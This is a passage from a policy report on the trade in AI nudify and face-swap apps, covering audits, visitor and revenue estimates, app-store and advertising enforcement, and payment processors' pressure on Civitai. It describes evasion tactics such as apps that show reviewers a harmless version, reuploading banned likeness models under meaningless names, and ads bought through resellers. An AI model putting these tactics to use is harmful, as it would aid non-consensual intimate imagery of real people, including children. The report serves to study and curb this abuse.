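Requiring proof of consent would address the central problem more directly. Before publishing a likeness model, a hub could ask the person depicted to confirm that they agree, for instance with a live video that it compares with the model's sample pictures. A few of Civitai's paid requests included claims of consent that could not be verified, which showed that the uploader's word is not enough. The check is practical for adapters because each one usually depicts one person and needs approval only once. An editing demo receives a new face with every request, so its operator would have to check every visitor, and most free demos would probably block sexual edits instead. With either kind of check, the hub would collect sensitive data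 about people's faces.

Checking a file's fingerprint takes less work than opening the file or making a picture with it. A standard program can reduce a file of any size to a short code that is, for practical purposes, unique to it. If a hub keeps the codes of everything it removes, it can refuse an identical copy when someone uploads it. If hubs had shared their lists, Hugging Face could have recognised unaltered copies of the models that people brought over from Civitai in 2025. An altered file gets a new code, so the method works better against bulk copying than against one determined person.

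Shared lists would also have to record why each file was removed. Civitai bans every model of a real person, while Hugging Face's rule on sexual content covers only some of them, so a match with Civitai's list would not prove a violation on Hugging Face. The hubs could start with files that both prohibit, such as models for making CSAM and adapters openly advertised for making nude images of a named person.

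## How consumer apps package image models

Someone who downloads a likeness adapter from a hub still has to install software, find a compatible base model, and own or rent a suitable graphics card. An app wrapper sells the finished picture to people who have done none of this and may not know what a base model is.

The customer uploads a photograph through a web page or phone app. The operator's software sends it to a rented computer, which runs the model and returns the result. Phones do little of the processing. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) read the privacy policies of apps that put one person's face on another's body. Of the 98 policies that covered face data, 81 described processing on remote computers and 17 on the device.

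Customers usually open an account, buy credits and spend them on pictures. Operators find customers through search engines, advertisements and affiliates, who promote the site for a share of the sales. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) studied 20 websites that offer to undress the person in a photograph. Eight had affiliate schemes, and the six that disclosed their terms paid affiliates between 25% and 50% of sales.

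An operator doesn't need its own model to run a nudify site. Five of the 20 sites sold access to theirs through an API, which lets another company's software send in photographs and collect the results. A buyer could use this to open a nudify site under a new name without knowing anything about AI. Prices ranged from $20 to $299, and the most expensive option included a manager and a marketing plan.

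The number of sites overstates the number of separate businesses. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) looked closely at 28 busy sites and found at least 12 groups of web addresses that seemed to share an operator because they had identical site icons.

### From hobbyists to schoolchildren

Before nudify sites existed, a person without technical skills had to pay someone who had them. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that makers on one deepfake forum charged an average of $87.50 for a commissioned video. It compares this with $0.64 on nudify sites, although that is mostly the price of a still image. A longer study by the same researchers gives an average of $0.31 for each site's cheapest paid plan. A teenager could pay either price with pocket money, and some sites deliver in about 15 seconds.

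The hobbyist's route also takes time, which gives people a chance to reconsider. With an app, a student can act on impulse and have a picture before a school break ends. Daffalla and colleagues cite a count by WIRED and Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, of publicly reported cases in 90 schools since 2023, involving more than 600 students. Schools and families probably keep many other cases private, and the count doesn't show which tool each pupil used. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) describes one case in which AI-made nudes of sixteen eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school.

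Few sites do much to keep children out. Of the 163 that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could reach from Britain on 1 April 2026, two verified the visitor's age. Another 61 asked visitors to click to confirm they were adults, and the other 100 did not ask about age. A child can start making pictures without a bank card, because these services typically offer one to five for free.

### Twenty nudification websites

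Gibson and colleagues gathered their sample from charities' lists and from articles that rank nudify apps, stopping when further searches turned up nothing new. They found 24 sites, 20 of which still worked in July 2024. Two researchers reviewed the first ten separately and largely agreed, and one of them then reviewed the rest. For ethical reasons they uploaded no photographs, so they recorded what the sites advertised without testing what they delivered.

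| What the researchers found | Sites out of 20 |
|---|---|
| AI undressing | 18 |
| Placing the person in a sexual scene | 9 |
| Changing the person's clothes, for example to lingerie | 5 |
| Sign-in with a Google account | 12 |
| Payment in cryptocurrency | 17 |
| Payment by PayPal | 8 |
| Payment by credit card | 7 |
| Terms of service that require the pictured person's consent | 10 |
| A notice about consent while the visitor uses the site | 7 |
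| Any check that the person had consented | 0 |

Of the two sites without AI undressing, one offered a face swap and the other charged $20 a picture for a human "expert" to do the work. Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in images of women.

On the cheapest paid plans, a picture cost between $0.06 and $1.00. Eight sites advertised free undressing but blurred the result or covered it with a large watermark so that visitors would pay to see it clearly. Seven included watermark removal in their most expensive plan. Viewers can tell from a watermark that a picture is fake, but with this pricing the heaviest users are the most likely to have pictures without one.

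Most nudify sites let customers sign in with Google, which saves them from creating a password and makes the site look respectable. In a sample of 20 sites, 60% offered it, and a later Indicator audit of 85 sites, cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), found it on 53 (62%). Five of the 20 sites took only cryptocurrency, and four gave a 10 to 20% discount for using it.

Half of the sites required consent somewhere in their terms of service, and seven said that the person pictured must be an adult, but visitors could ignore both rules. The city attorney's complaint alleges that the sites it covers also demand consent in their terms but accept any photograph. Gibson and colleagues point out that parts of the sex industry already check performers' identity documents and compare their faces with uploaded material. A nudify site could do the same, but it would lose most of its customers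 if, as its marketing suggests, most of them want pictures of women who haven't consented.

### Visitors and revenue

People still quote Graphika's figure for 2023 most often, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies online harm, has published two later counts. The first is in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*.

| Count | Period | Sites | Monthly traffic |
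|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika | One month in 2023 | 34 | More than 24 million unique visitors |
| ISD, first count | May 2025 | 31 | Almost 21 million visits |
| ISD, second count | December 2025 to March 2026, average | 181 | 40.1 million unique visitors |

The latest count covers more than five times as many sites as Graphika's, so the rise from 24 million to 40 million visitors is not a growth rate. The average site had about 700,000 visitors in Graphika's sample and about 220,000 in the new one, probably because the wider search picked up many small sites. One site had more than 9 million visitors, over a fifth of the 40 million.

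The 40.1 million figure also probably counts someone who tries three sites three times. ISD included general photo editors and face-swap sites that could produce sexual images, so some visitors wanted something harmless. But the figure leaves out phone apps and the nudify bots on the messaging service Telegram, of which ISD found at least 36. The ten busiest sites had 161 million visits in three months. Just over half of these came directly, without a search or a link from another site, which suggests that many visitors were returning.

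Revenue is much harder to estimate because the operators don't publish accounts. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites Indicator's estimate of more than $36 million for the trade. CameraForensics' *The rise of nudifying tools and their threats to children* (2025), apparently referring to the same estimate, gives "up to $36 million per year". Since the figure is a minimum in one source and a maximum in the other, the safest reading is tens of millions of dollars a year.

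One operator's own claim suggests that this is the right order of magnitude. According to ISD, a nudify site says it has paid affiliates more than $2.6 million, at up to 40% of sales. If that is true, the customers those affiliates brought in spent at least

$2.6 million ÷ 0.40 = $6.5 million

on that one site, over a period it doesn't specify.

Even $36 million a year comes to only $3 million a month, or about 14 cents for each of the 21 million visits that ISD counted to just 31 sites in May 2025, so most visits must bring in nothing. Revenue is a poor guide to the number of fakes, because visitors can make a few for free and subscribers may pay for many more than they make.

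### The face-swap audit

Unlike nudify sites, dual-use apps aren't openly marketed for making sexual images. Daffalla and colleagues collected 420 face-swap apps from Apple's and Google's app stores. They tested each one as an ordinary customer would use it, paying where necessary and not trying to get around any refusals.

Each test used a clothed picture of one person and a nude picture of another, both AI-generated so that no real person appeared in the result. The researchers ran the test with a light-skinned woman, a dark-skinned woman, a light-skinned man and a dark-skinned man. They called an app unsafe if it completed all four swaps, partially safe if it refused some, and safe if it refused them all.

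| Result | Apple | Google | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Partially safe | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Safe | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |
| Apps tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

The difference between the stores is too large to be due to chance. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that Google's rule requiring generative AI apps to block forbidden content may explain it, since Apple has no equivalent rule. Eight of the 16 partially safe apps had filters that failed only on a picture of a dark-skinned person.

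None of the tested apps described itself as a nudify app in its store listing, and nothing else in the apps' documentation distinguished safe apps from unsafe ones. Terms of service that banned sexual images or required consent were about as common among unsafe apps as among safe ones. Some apps displayed a warning against explicit images but still generated them.

The 70% applies only to the 155 apps that the researchers could test, and they excluded 265 others:

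- 82 had no face-swap feature, despite appearing in the search;
- 83 swapped faces in a way the test didn't cover, of which 50 offered only the developer's own template pictures and 33 worked on video, a live camera or group photographs;
- 81 had disappeared from the store or did not work;
- 19 were not in English, were too old for the test phones or had some other problem.

The estimate should exclude apps without a face-swap feature. It should include the 83 that swap faces in other ways if the question is how many face-swap apps of any kind will make a nude. Of those 83, 50 use templates, and they count as safe for this purpose because none included a nude template, although 22 had suggestive ones. It is not known whether the other 33 would make a nude. If none would, 109 of the 238 working face-swap apps are unsafe, or 46%. If all would, the total is 142, or 60%. The headline figure is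 therefore right for apps that combine any two pictures, but somewhat high for face-swap apps in general.

The 43 apps that were no longer in the stores could shift the result in either direction. If Apple or Google removed them for making nudes, the original collection was worse than the surviving sample. The researchers also searched for only one phrase, so they probably missed many apps, including photo editors that offer the same feature under another name.

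A count of apps doesn't measure use. The most popular app in the sample, with more than 100 million installations on Android, was partially safe. The unsafe apps together had almost 60 million downloads from Google's store, according to an Indicator article quoted in beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores...* (2026). Most users may have wanted only harmless swaps, such as putting a friend's face on a film star. But Indicator also reports that many developers advertised on pornography sites while keeping their store descriptions tame, so the missing filters were probably not all oversights.

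### Which models the apps run

Traffic to these apps supports the case against open weights only if the apps run on open-weight models, and operators seldom disclose which models they use. Face-swap apps and undressing sites probably differ in whether they use open-weight models.

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that early face-swap programs located landmarks such as the eyes and mouth, then stretched one face to fit over another. Modern ones use neural networks, but these can be small and specialised, with no connection to Stable Diffusion or Flux. In the audit, the tester also supplied the nude body, so the app didn't have to generate one. Removing nudity from a base model's training data would therefore do little about such apps, but a filter on the uploaded picture would stop most of them.

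Undressing a person in a photo requires inpainting, in which a model fills in a chosen part of the picture, such as the area covered by clothes. The model has to invent a body there, and open-weight diffusion models are good at this, but they are not the only option. Gibson and colleagues report that some nudify sites claim to have been in business since 2018, four years before the first Stable Diffusion release.

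A closed model with weak safeguards can serve the same customers. *From Celebrities to Anyone* cites an estimate that Grok, the image generator built into the social network X, produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. A class action against Grok's developer, xAI, alleges that abusers also used the model through apps from other companies that had licensed it, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026).

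Several sources do connect nudify apps with open models:

- Gibson and colleagues report that many of the 20 sites refer to having built on open-source models, but they give no number and name no model.
- *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) states that more than 200 nudify services build on such models, without tracing any one of them.
- ISD describes Stable Diffusion and Flux as typical foundations, again without evidence for particular sites.
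- The San Francisco complaint alleges that the sites exploit open-source image models, and describes how people fine-tune them to undress a photograph.

The city's lawyers seemed less certain in public, though reports differ. According to Government Technology, Deputy City Attorney Karun Tilak said at the press conference that it was not entirely clear which programs the sites used, but that older versions of Stable Diffusion would probably be capable of it. SFist's *SF City Attorney Sues the Websites That Are Cranking Out AI Deepfake...* (2024) reported him as saying that Stable Diffusion was used to create several of them. A trial might have resolved this, but Indicator's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* quoted the city attorney as saying that two defendants had settled and that he expected default judgments against at least three more. A court gives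 a default judgment when a defendant fails to respond, without anyone having to prove which model a site used.

A stronger test may come from the xAI case. In July 2026 the plaintiffs added Stability AI as a defendant (Michigan Public, 2026). They allege that nudify apps were built on its open-weight models, and they want to represent everyone in the United States whose childhood photographs were sexualised with those apps. To show who belongs to that group, their lawyers would have to establish which apps used the models, perhaps by obtaining the operators' records. So far, Lieff Cabraser has published only the allegation.

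The best technical evidence comes from an anonymous forum. *From Celebrities to Anyone* used commercial detection software to guess which model had made each sexual fake posted there in early 2026. The software attributed 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15% to Flux. It attributed 67% of the videos to Wan and 7% to Hunyuan. The study gives no error rate for these guesses, but they are consistent with the models that forum users shared adapters for.

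However, the analysis left out 2,363 real photographs that had been altered to remove the subject's clothes, because the software tends to misclassify these as genuine. Most nudify apps sell this kind of image. The results are therefore better evidence about hobbyists than about apps, and even the evidence about hobbyists is uncertain, since forum users also posted links to nudify sites and may have used them. Researchers could submit AI-made portraits to a sample of apps and analyse the resulting images, but they would first need software that can identify the model behind a partly altered photograph.

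Hobbyists' use of open models is well documented by the adapters on the hubs, the guides on the forum and the pictures themselves. Commercial apps' use of them is mostly inferred. For undressing sites the inference is reasonable, because an open model costs little or nothing to license, no supplier can refuse the request, and SDXL runs in 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which is consistent with a price of six cents a picture. For face-swap apps there is hardly any evidence either way. Nobody yet knows how many of the 40 million monthly visitors use an open-weight model, or how many of those models are too old to be affected by a safeguard in the next release.

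## App stores and advertising as gatekeepers

Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores without knowing which model it runs. They decide which apps people can find, what age rating each one gets and who may sell them. Both companies ban nudify apps, but they take a share of the revenue from any they miss.

### What a store can do

App stores review apps before anyone can download them. Google bans apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank, and Apple bans pornographic material, according to *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published in January 2026 by the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group that investigates large technology companies.

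App store review should catch an app that openly offers to undress people. To catch a dual-use app, a reviewer would have to upload a test picture and ask for a nude, as Daffalla and colleagues did in their audit. Most of the face-swap apps in that audit failed the test, so either reviewers don't routinely run such a test or many apps change after passing it.

A store can also block a search term, leave an app out of its search results and refuse the developer's advertisements. This mainly affects people browsing the store, because anyone who follows a link from a website goes straight to the app's page.

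Age ratings depend on what developers tell the stores about their own apps. One video app that undressed a woman in the January tests was rated 13 and over in Google's store and 9 and over in Apple's. An accurate rating would keep some children from using such an app, but it would not protect the people in the pictures.

Apple and Google take up to 30% of in-app purchases, such as subscriptions and packs of credits. They process these payments, so they could refuse them. This would reduce the seller's income but wouldn't stop the free pictures that many of these apps offer to attract customers.

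The harshest penalty is to expel the developer, which Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) already threatened for anyone who tried to trick the review process. Expulsion is a serious loss for a company with an established name and a popular app, but it matters much less to someone who publishes cheap apps under many names.

### Three investigations in 2026

The Tech Transparency Project tested apps from Apple's and Google's app stores three times during the year, using AI-generated pictures of women. The second report was *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, and the third was *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026).

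| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the group found apps | Searches, plus a list from CNBC | Top 10 results for 7 terms | Top 15 results for 14 terms, on a child's accounts |
| Apps that undressed women | 47 Apple, 55 Google | 18 of 46 Apple, 20 of 49 Google | 135 in all |
| Total downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Total revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
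| Removals soon afterwards | 27 or 28 Apple, 31 Google | 15 Apple, 7 Google | No number given |

Thirty-eight of the apps in the January figures were in both stores, so the group had found 64 different apps. The count rose to 135 in October, but the group had searched for more terms and looked further down the results, so the number of apps available may not have doubled. The January and April counts also include apps that would only put a woman in a bikini or other minimal clothing, which can humiliate her but isn't always nudity.

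In the April report, which has the best evidence about search, about 40% of the apps that came up could digitally undress women. In three of the seven searches in Apple's store, the first result was an advertisement, sold by Apple, for such an app. Both stores also suggested search terms that led to more of these apps.

One of the April tests also revealed which model an app runs, something that is rarely known. Grok's own app refused to undress a woman, but another company's app that used Grok produced the image. The second app's developer confirmed that it relied on Grok, said it had not known the model could do this, and tightened its settings. A closed model can therefore produce nudes through another company's app even when its maker's own app blocks them.

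For the October investigation, the group set up two Apple and two Google accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy and turned on parental controls for one account in each store. By then both stores blocked four of the 14 search terms, and Apple blocked a fifth. At least three of these terms had still worked in April. The other terms, mostly ordinary phrases for face swaps, photo editing and AI video, still led each account to dozens of nudify apps it could download, with or without parental controls. Both stores also showed the accounts advertisements for these apps.

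The group had set parental controls to allow only apps rated for 13-year-olds, but the controls failed largely because many nudify apps had that rating. Parents who have to approve each download may see only what looks like an ordinary photo editor with a suitable rating.

Apple and Google removed some of the apps during the investigation, but the copies already on the test phones kept working. Removing an app from the store prevents new downloads but doesn't stop an installed copy from sending photographs to the developer's server.

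### What the totals count

The figures of 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue come from AppMagic, a firm that estimates app sales. They cover all uses of the 135 apps, including ordinary edits such as removing a stranger from a holiday picture. They don't measure how many people made sexual images, or how many of those images showed someone who had not consented.

A comparison with the earlier investigations shows what changed. The average app had about 11 million downloads in January, 13 million in April and

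5.5 billion ÷ 135 ≈ 41 million

in October. Average revenue rose even more, from about $2 million in January to $29 million in October. The most likely reason is that the October search terms brought in very popular general photo and video editors, which can undress someone but which most people use for other things.

The apps would account for 5.5 million abusive downloads if one download in a thousand led to an abusive image, and 550 million if one in ten did. AppMagic's data give no reason to prefer either figure. The apps' revenue is about a hundred times the tens of millions of dollars that nudify websites probably earn in a year. Some of that gap is because the app revenue built up over several years, but most of the money almost certainly came from ordinary editing.

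The totals help explain why stores might hesitate to remove a popular editor. At the full 30% rate, commission on $3.9 billion would be almost $1.2 billion. Removal also takes a useful tool away from many people, so asking the developer to add a filter is often more sensible. A retest in April suggests that this can partly work. Two apps that had made nudes in January no longer did so, although both would still put a woman in a bikini.

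### A network of disguised apps

On 2 November 2026, WIRED described a network of more than 400 linked apps and domains that Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics had investigated. *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026) reports that the apps claimed to offer services such as pet portraits, language lessons and fitness coaching. Some users saw only those features, while others saw a tool for putting a person from a photograph into sexual scenes, some of them violent.

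After installation, each app contacted a remote server that determined which version the user saw. Reaching the app through a sexual advertisement on Facebook or Instagram seemed to be one trigger for the hidden version, but the researchers did not identify every trigger.

The figure of 400 includes websites as well as apps. In September, 27 of the apps were live in Google's store, with more than 350,000 downloads in total, over 100,000 of them for a single app. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026) adds that the operator at one point registered about 30 app websites a week. Google had removed most of the apps before WIRED contacted it, and Apple removed 19 afterwards.

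Apple's explanation differs slightly from Bouchaud's. In a statement quoted in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026), the company said that the apps complied with its rules at review and that the developers later replaced the content on the website each app loads. Both accounts may be true, but they call for different remedies. Apple can catch developers who swap the content after approval by opening the app again a week later. But if a server chooses a version for each user, Apple may see the same harmless pet portraits the second time.

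Suppose each check has a probability p of bringing up the hidden version. The chance that n checks all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 20% chance of revealing the hidden version of an app, ten checks would miss it only about 11% of the time. But if the app shows that version only to people who came through an advertisement, and no reviewer ever does, extra checks achieve nothing. Reviewers would have to reach the app the same way its customers do.

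### What later checks could catch

The advertisements may be easier to check than the apps. An explicit advertisement that links to a pet-portrait app is suspicious even if no one can bring up the app's hidden version. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can see the advertisement and its link, while Apple and Google can see the app and its developer. If the three companies routinely shared this information, Apple and Google could investigate an app as soon as Meta rejected an advertisement for it.

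Stores also have their own evidence. One user had written in a public Google Play review that an app in the network contained templates for making CSAM. Bouchaud connected many of the apps through their code and web domains. A store could do the same by checking whether a new app contacts a server already linked to a banned app. Ordinary developers may use the same hosting companies and standard software as a banned developer, so a match should lead to a closer look, not automatic removal.

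Stricter identity checks would make it harder for a banned developer to return. A store could require company records or an identity document before it publishes an app, and link accounts that share an owner or a bank account. These checks would place a burden on hobbyists and on developers with good reasons to stay anonymous. They would also fail against someone who pays others to register accounts.

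Apple says it suspended tens of thousands of apps in a year for changing after approval, a figure that covers deceptive apps of every kind. The tactic still continues. *Fake Meta Ads Manager in the App Store* (Tsai, 2026) reports that 19 apps that stole business logins had also changed after approval, and that Apple had sold some of them its top search advertisement.

### Meta and its advertisers

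Meta bans advertisements for nudify apps and has gone further against their sellers than either app store has. In early 2025 it shared more than 3,800 web addresses for these apps with other technology companies through Lantern, an industry programme for sharing warnings, according to The Next Web (2026). That June it sued Joy Timeline HK, a Hong Kong company that had run more than 87,000 advertisements for its nudify app across at least 135 Facebook pages. Meta also announced new software to detect these advertisements.

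Indicator found more than 10,000 nudify advertisements on Meta's platforms before those measures and thousands more afterwards. In a later audit, it counted at least 11,336 since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them and left 1,616 in place. Removal comes too late for people who have already clicked on an advertisement, and these reached millions of users before or without being removed.

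The counts do not show whether the lawsuit or the software reduced the total number of advertisements. Joy Timeline alone ran several times as many advertisements as Indicator found from all sellers in 2026, which could mean that the trade has shrunk or that outside researchers see only a small part of it. Bouchaud found tens of thousands of explicit advertisements in 2026 for the network of disguised apps alone, so the second explanation seems at least partly right.

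Meta told WIRED that it had banned the Hong Kong company linked to that network in 2025, after the company failed to comply with a cease-and-desist letter. The advertisements continued in 2026 despite the ban, and Bouchaud says the operator paid for them under false names. After WIRED shared its list of domains, Meta took action against 11,600 advertising accounts and 15,000 pages, among others, and blocked 209 apps from advertising.

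Resellers make it even harder to identify advertisers. In July 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found explicit ads for AI apps. The ads listed GatherOne, an agency that resells Meta advertising, as both advertiser and payer, so the public record identified the agency instead of the app's owner. GatherOne said it had permanently ended advertising access for the business behind one app, according to Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026). Meta could require every reseller to verify and disclose the business that is really paying, and hold resellers responsible if they don't.

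### The San Francisco letters and Apple's new rules

San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sent Apple and Google each a cease-and-desist letter in mid-July 2026 over a total of 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. Most were advertised as face-swapping tools. Chiu accused the companies of aiding and abetting the sale of illegal deepfake pornography under California law by hosting the apps, processing their payments and taking a cut, TechSpot reported. He gave them 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with the developers, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026).

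Apple said it had removed three of the apps and was terminating their developers' accounts, while four others had to fix violations or face removal. 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*, which published the statement, does not explain what happened to the eighth. Google said it acts on apps that people report. In August, a month after the letters, Apple pulled another app, promoted in Meta ads, that let users make pornographic deepfakes of real people (Mendes, 2026, *Apple pulls AI ‘nudify’ app promoted in Meta ads*).

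Apple changed its guidelines on 16 October 2026, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the accounts for a 13-year-old. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) describes two main changes. Apps must now actively prevent and remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones. A new rule forbids apps from hiding their purpose during review, and developers who break it can lose their accounts.

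The rule about hidden features adds little, because Apple already banned them and expelled developers for deceiving reviewers. Tsai (2026) notes in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* that Apple says so in its own announcement, and argues that review can only deal with such deception after it happens.

The duty to prevent these images could matter more. Google already had a similar rule, which may be why Daffalla and colleagues found that a smaller share of face-swap apps were unsafe in its store (59%) than in Apple's (80%). If the same audit a year from now found similar shares in both stores, that would be some evidence that the rule works, although at 59%, most of these apps could still make nudes.

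Stricter enforcement can also harm innocent developers. Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran Apple's App Review, wrote about an AI photo app developer whose account Apple terminated for dishonesty. Apple's termination letter cited no app, date or screenshot. Shoemaker says a separate fraud team used to make these decisions, but that reviewers have made them since about mid-2026, apparently without oversight. He does not prove that this developer was innocent, but a developer who could lose every app they own should at least learn what they are accused of and have someone outside the review team check the decision.

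### Whether removals reduce use

No published study appears to have measured how many people made sexual images with these apps before and after a removal. The public figures count apps, advertisements, accounts and downloads. The April retest showed that two apps had changed what they would produce, but it did not measure what their users did next.

A George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers gives some reason to expect that users shut out of app stores would go elsewhere. More than half said they had used a nudification tool to make an image of themselves or someone else, and more than a third said they had been victims. Chad Steel, who led the survey, told Bloomberg that many teenagers already know how to reach these services through messaging apps or websites. The share of users includes teenagers who made images only of themselves, but it is still surprisingly high, so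 it would be important to know how the researchers recruited participants.

To measure the effect of a removal, researchers would need to know the change in use of the removed apps, R, and the change everywhere else, E:

total change = (R after − R before) + (E after − E before)

Use of the removed apps would not fall to zero at once, because installed copies keep working. If half of the lost use moved to websites, total use would fall by only half as much as app use did. Apple and Google know how many people download an app and how much they spend, but only the developer is likely to know how many sexual images it produced. To measure use on websites, researchers could start with traffic. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted visitors to nudify websites from December 2025 to March 2026, which includes the January removals, but an average over those four months can't show whether visits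 rose after the removals.

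## Payment processors and other suppliers that can withdraw service

Nudify websites and model-sharing hubs mostly sell outside the app stores, so Apple and Google do not handle their payments. The sites and hubs depend on other companies to charge customers' cards, rent them computers and keep them online. Any of these suppliers can stop serving them, sometimes within days. Civitai provides the best evidence of the effect of losing a supplier, because it lost its card payments on a known date in 2025 and some figures exist from before and after.

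### Who handles a card payment

When a customer buys $10 of credits by card, the merchant sends a payment request to a processor such as Stripe, which runs the online checkout. The processor passes it to an acquiring bank, which collects card payments for merchants. The acquiring bank sends it through a card network, usually Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. If that bank approves the payment, the merchant receives the money, minus fees for the companies in between.

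The acquiring bank carries much of the risk. If customers dispute their charges and the merchant has vanished, the bank may have to cover the refunds. Card networks can also fine the bank if its merchants break network rules. The bank therefore writes those rules into its contracts with processors, and processors write them into their terms for merchants.

A small site brings in too little money to justify much risk. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* gave Stripe's standard charge in 2023 as 2.9% plus 30 cents, so on a payment of P dollars

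fee = 0.029 × P + 0.30

That is 59 cents on a $10 purchase. A site with 30,000 such purchases a month would bring in less than $18,000 in fees, and the banks and the card network take part of that. A processor may reasonably decide that this isn't worth the risk of a fine or a scandal. Nudify sites also have a good reason to sell credits in packs, because the fixed 30-cent fee is five times the price of a six-cent picture.

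A merchant can change processors, but nearly all processors rely on the same two card networks. Some specialise in businesses that others consider high-risk, such as pornography and gambling, and usually charge them a higher fee. These processors still need an acquiring bank and must follow the networks' rules. A few companies can therefore set terms for thousands of sites that have no direct contract with them.

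### How Civitai lost its card payments

Stripe handled Civitai's payments in 2023, although Stripe's policy barred businesses that sell pornography. Civitai moved to another provider in August 2024, as it announced in *Paddle* (2024). Civitai (2025) wrote that payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai did not name the processors, and their version of events is not public.

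Civitai tried to keep its sexual content by restricting some of it. On 23 April 2025 it banned depictions of incest, self-harm, several fetishes, guns pointed at people, and "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. Likeness models stayed up, but 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that the site stopped people from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

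Civitai lost card payments despite the new rules. On 20 May it announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* that its processor would withdraw that Friday, but the processor withdrew a day early. Civitai urged users to buy annual memberships and large packs of Buzz, its site currency, before the deadline. It promised cryptocurrency and direct bank transfers within about a week and a new card processor within a month. When users asked why it didn't now reverse the April rules, it replied that specialist processors would not begin talks without them.

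On 22 May, the day card payments stopped working, Civitai banned all models and pictures of real people, however innocent. The ban covered fan art of a film character if it showed the actor's face. In *Policy Update* (2025), the company said that it had to do this to continue its talks with specialist payment partners, and that it had to finish the removal that week.

Civitai also cited two laws, the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law on NCII that President Trump had signed that week. Payment pressure was therefore not the only cause, though Civitai had some reason to prefer blaming legislators to angry users. The laws do not explain the timing well, because neither required a hub to delete its likeness models within a week, while the payment partners apparently did. The laws may have influenced what those partners asked for.

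Civitai did not get the promised card processor in June. It spent the summer selling Buzz through gift cards and cryptocurrency, and the number of buyers fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October it turned Civitai Green, which had been a filtered view of the main site, into a separate site without sexual content, where customers could pay by card through Stripe.

### Two sites in 2026

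According to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, Civitai separated its content further in April 2026, making the main address the general site and moving sexual content to a second one, largely because of pressure from payment processors. Sogni's *Civitai alternative* says the adult site takes only cryptocurrency, but Sogni is a competitor with an interest in making Civitai look inconvenient. Civitai's own weekly notes, collected in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), mention both card-paying members and cryptocurrency deposits.

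The two sites share their models. Since November 2026, an uploader has been able to give a model a separate title, description and cover picture on each site, while its files, versions and download count stay the same on both. Civitai checks the general site's listing for sexual content. The separation may satisfy a payment company, but both sites still offer the same models.

In September 2026 Civitai dropped its adult site's rule against sexual content involving mind-altered states, partly reversing one of the April 2025 restrictions. It kept its bans on non-consent and on drugs in sexual content. A payment company has the most influence while a site still hopes to keep or regain its service, so a site that can operate without card payments has less reason to follow card rules. The ban on real people is a more important test of this, and Civitai does not appear to have lifted it. In 2025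 it said it might allow likeness models again once the industry had a standard way to verify consent.

### What changed and what nobody measured

The ban made likeness models harder to find. 404 Media reported in July 2025 that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 of them and that more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face, so about one in ten had reappeared there after two months. Uploaders had given the copies meaningless names, so people could no longer find them by searching for a celebrity, as they could on Civitai. They had to know about a separate index that matched the copies to their old listings.

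The group that organised the copying began before Civitai announced the ban, after the company hinted that its rules would change. Members also shared software that moved models in batches. Wang and colleagues found an even earlier burst of copying, when a large batch of models made for forbidden or restricted purposes appeared on an outside archive on 24 April, the day after the first new rules. They suggest that the rules influenced developers' choice of platform. But so many uploads in one day could also be the work of someone using a program to copy the models, with no decision by the original uploaders. In either case, a hub that announces a deletion in advance gives people time to save the files.

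Other users moved to Tensor.Art, a rival site with a tool for importing models from Civitai. In July 2025 Tensor.Art announced that it would restrict sexual content and models of celebrities within 72 hours and switch off the import tool. The company cited requirements from credit card organisations and regulators, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025), and called the restrictions temporary.

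Payment companies can influence the rules at several hubs, whereas Civitai could control only its own site. Civitai's former users soon met similar rules at Tensor.Art, a competitor that also wanted to take card payments. Hugging Face sells subscriptions too, but it did not introduce similar rules, and there is no public sign that a payment company made the same demand there.

The available figures cover several different things:

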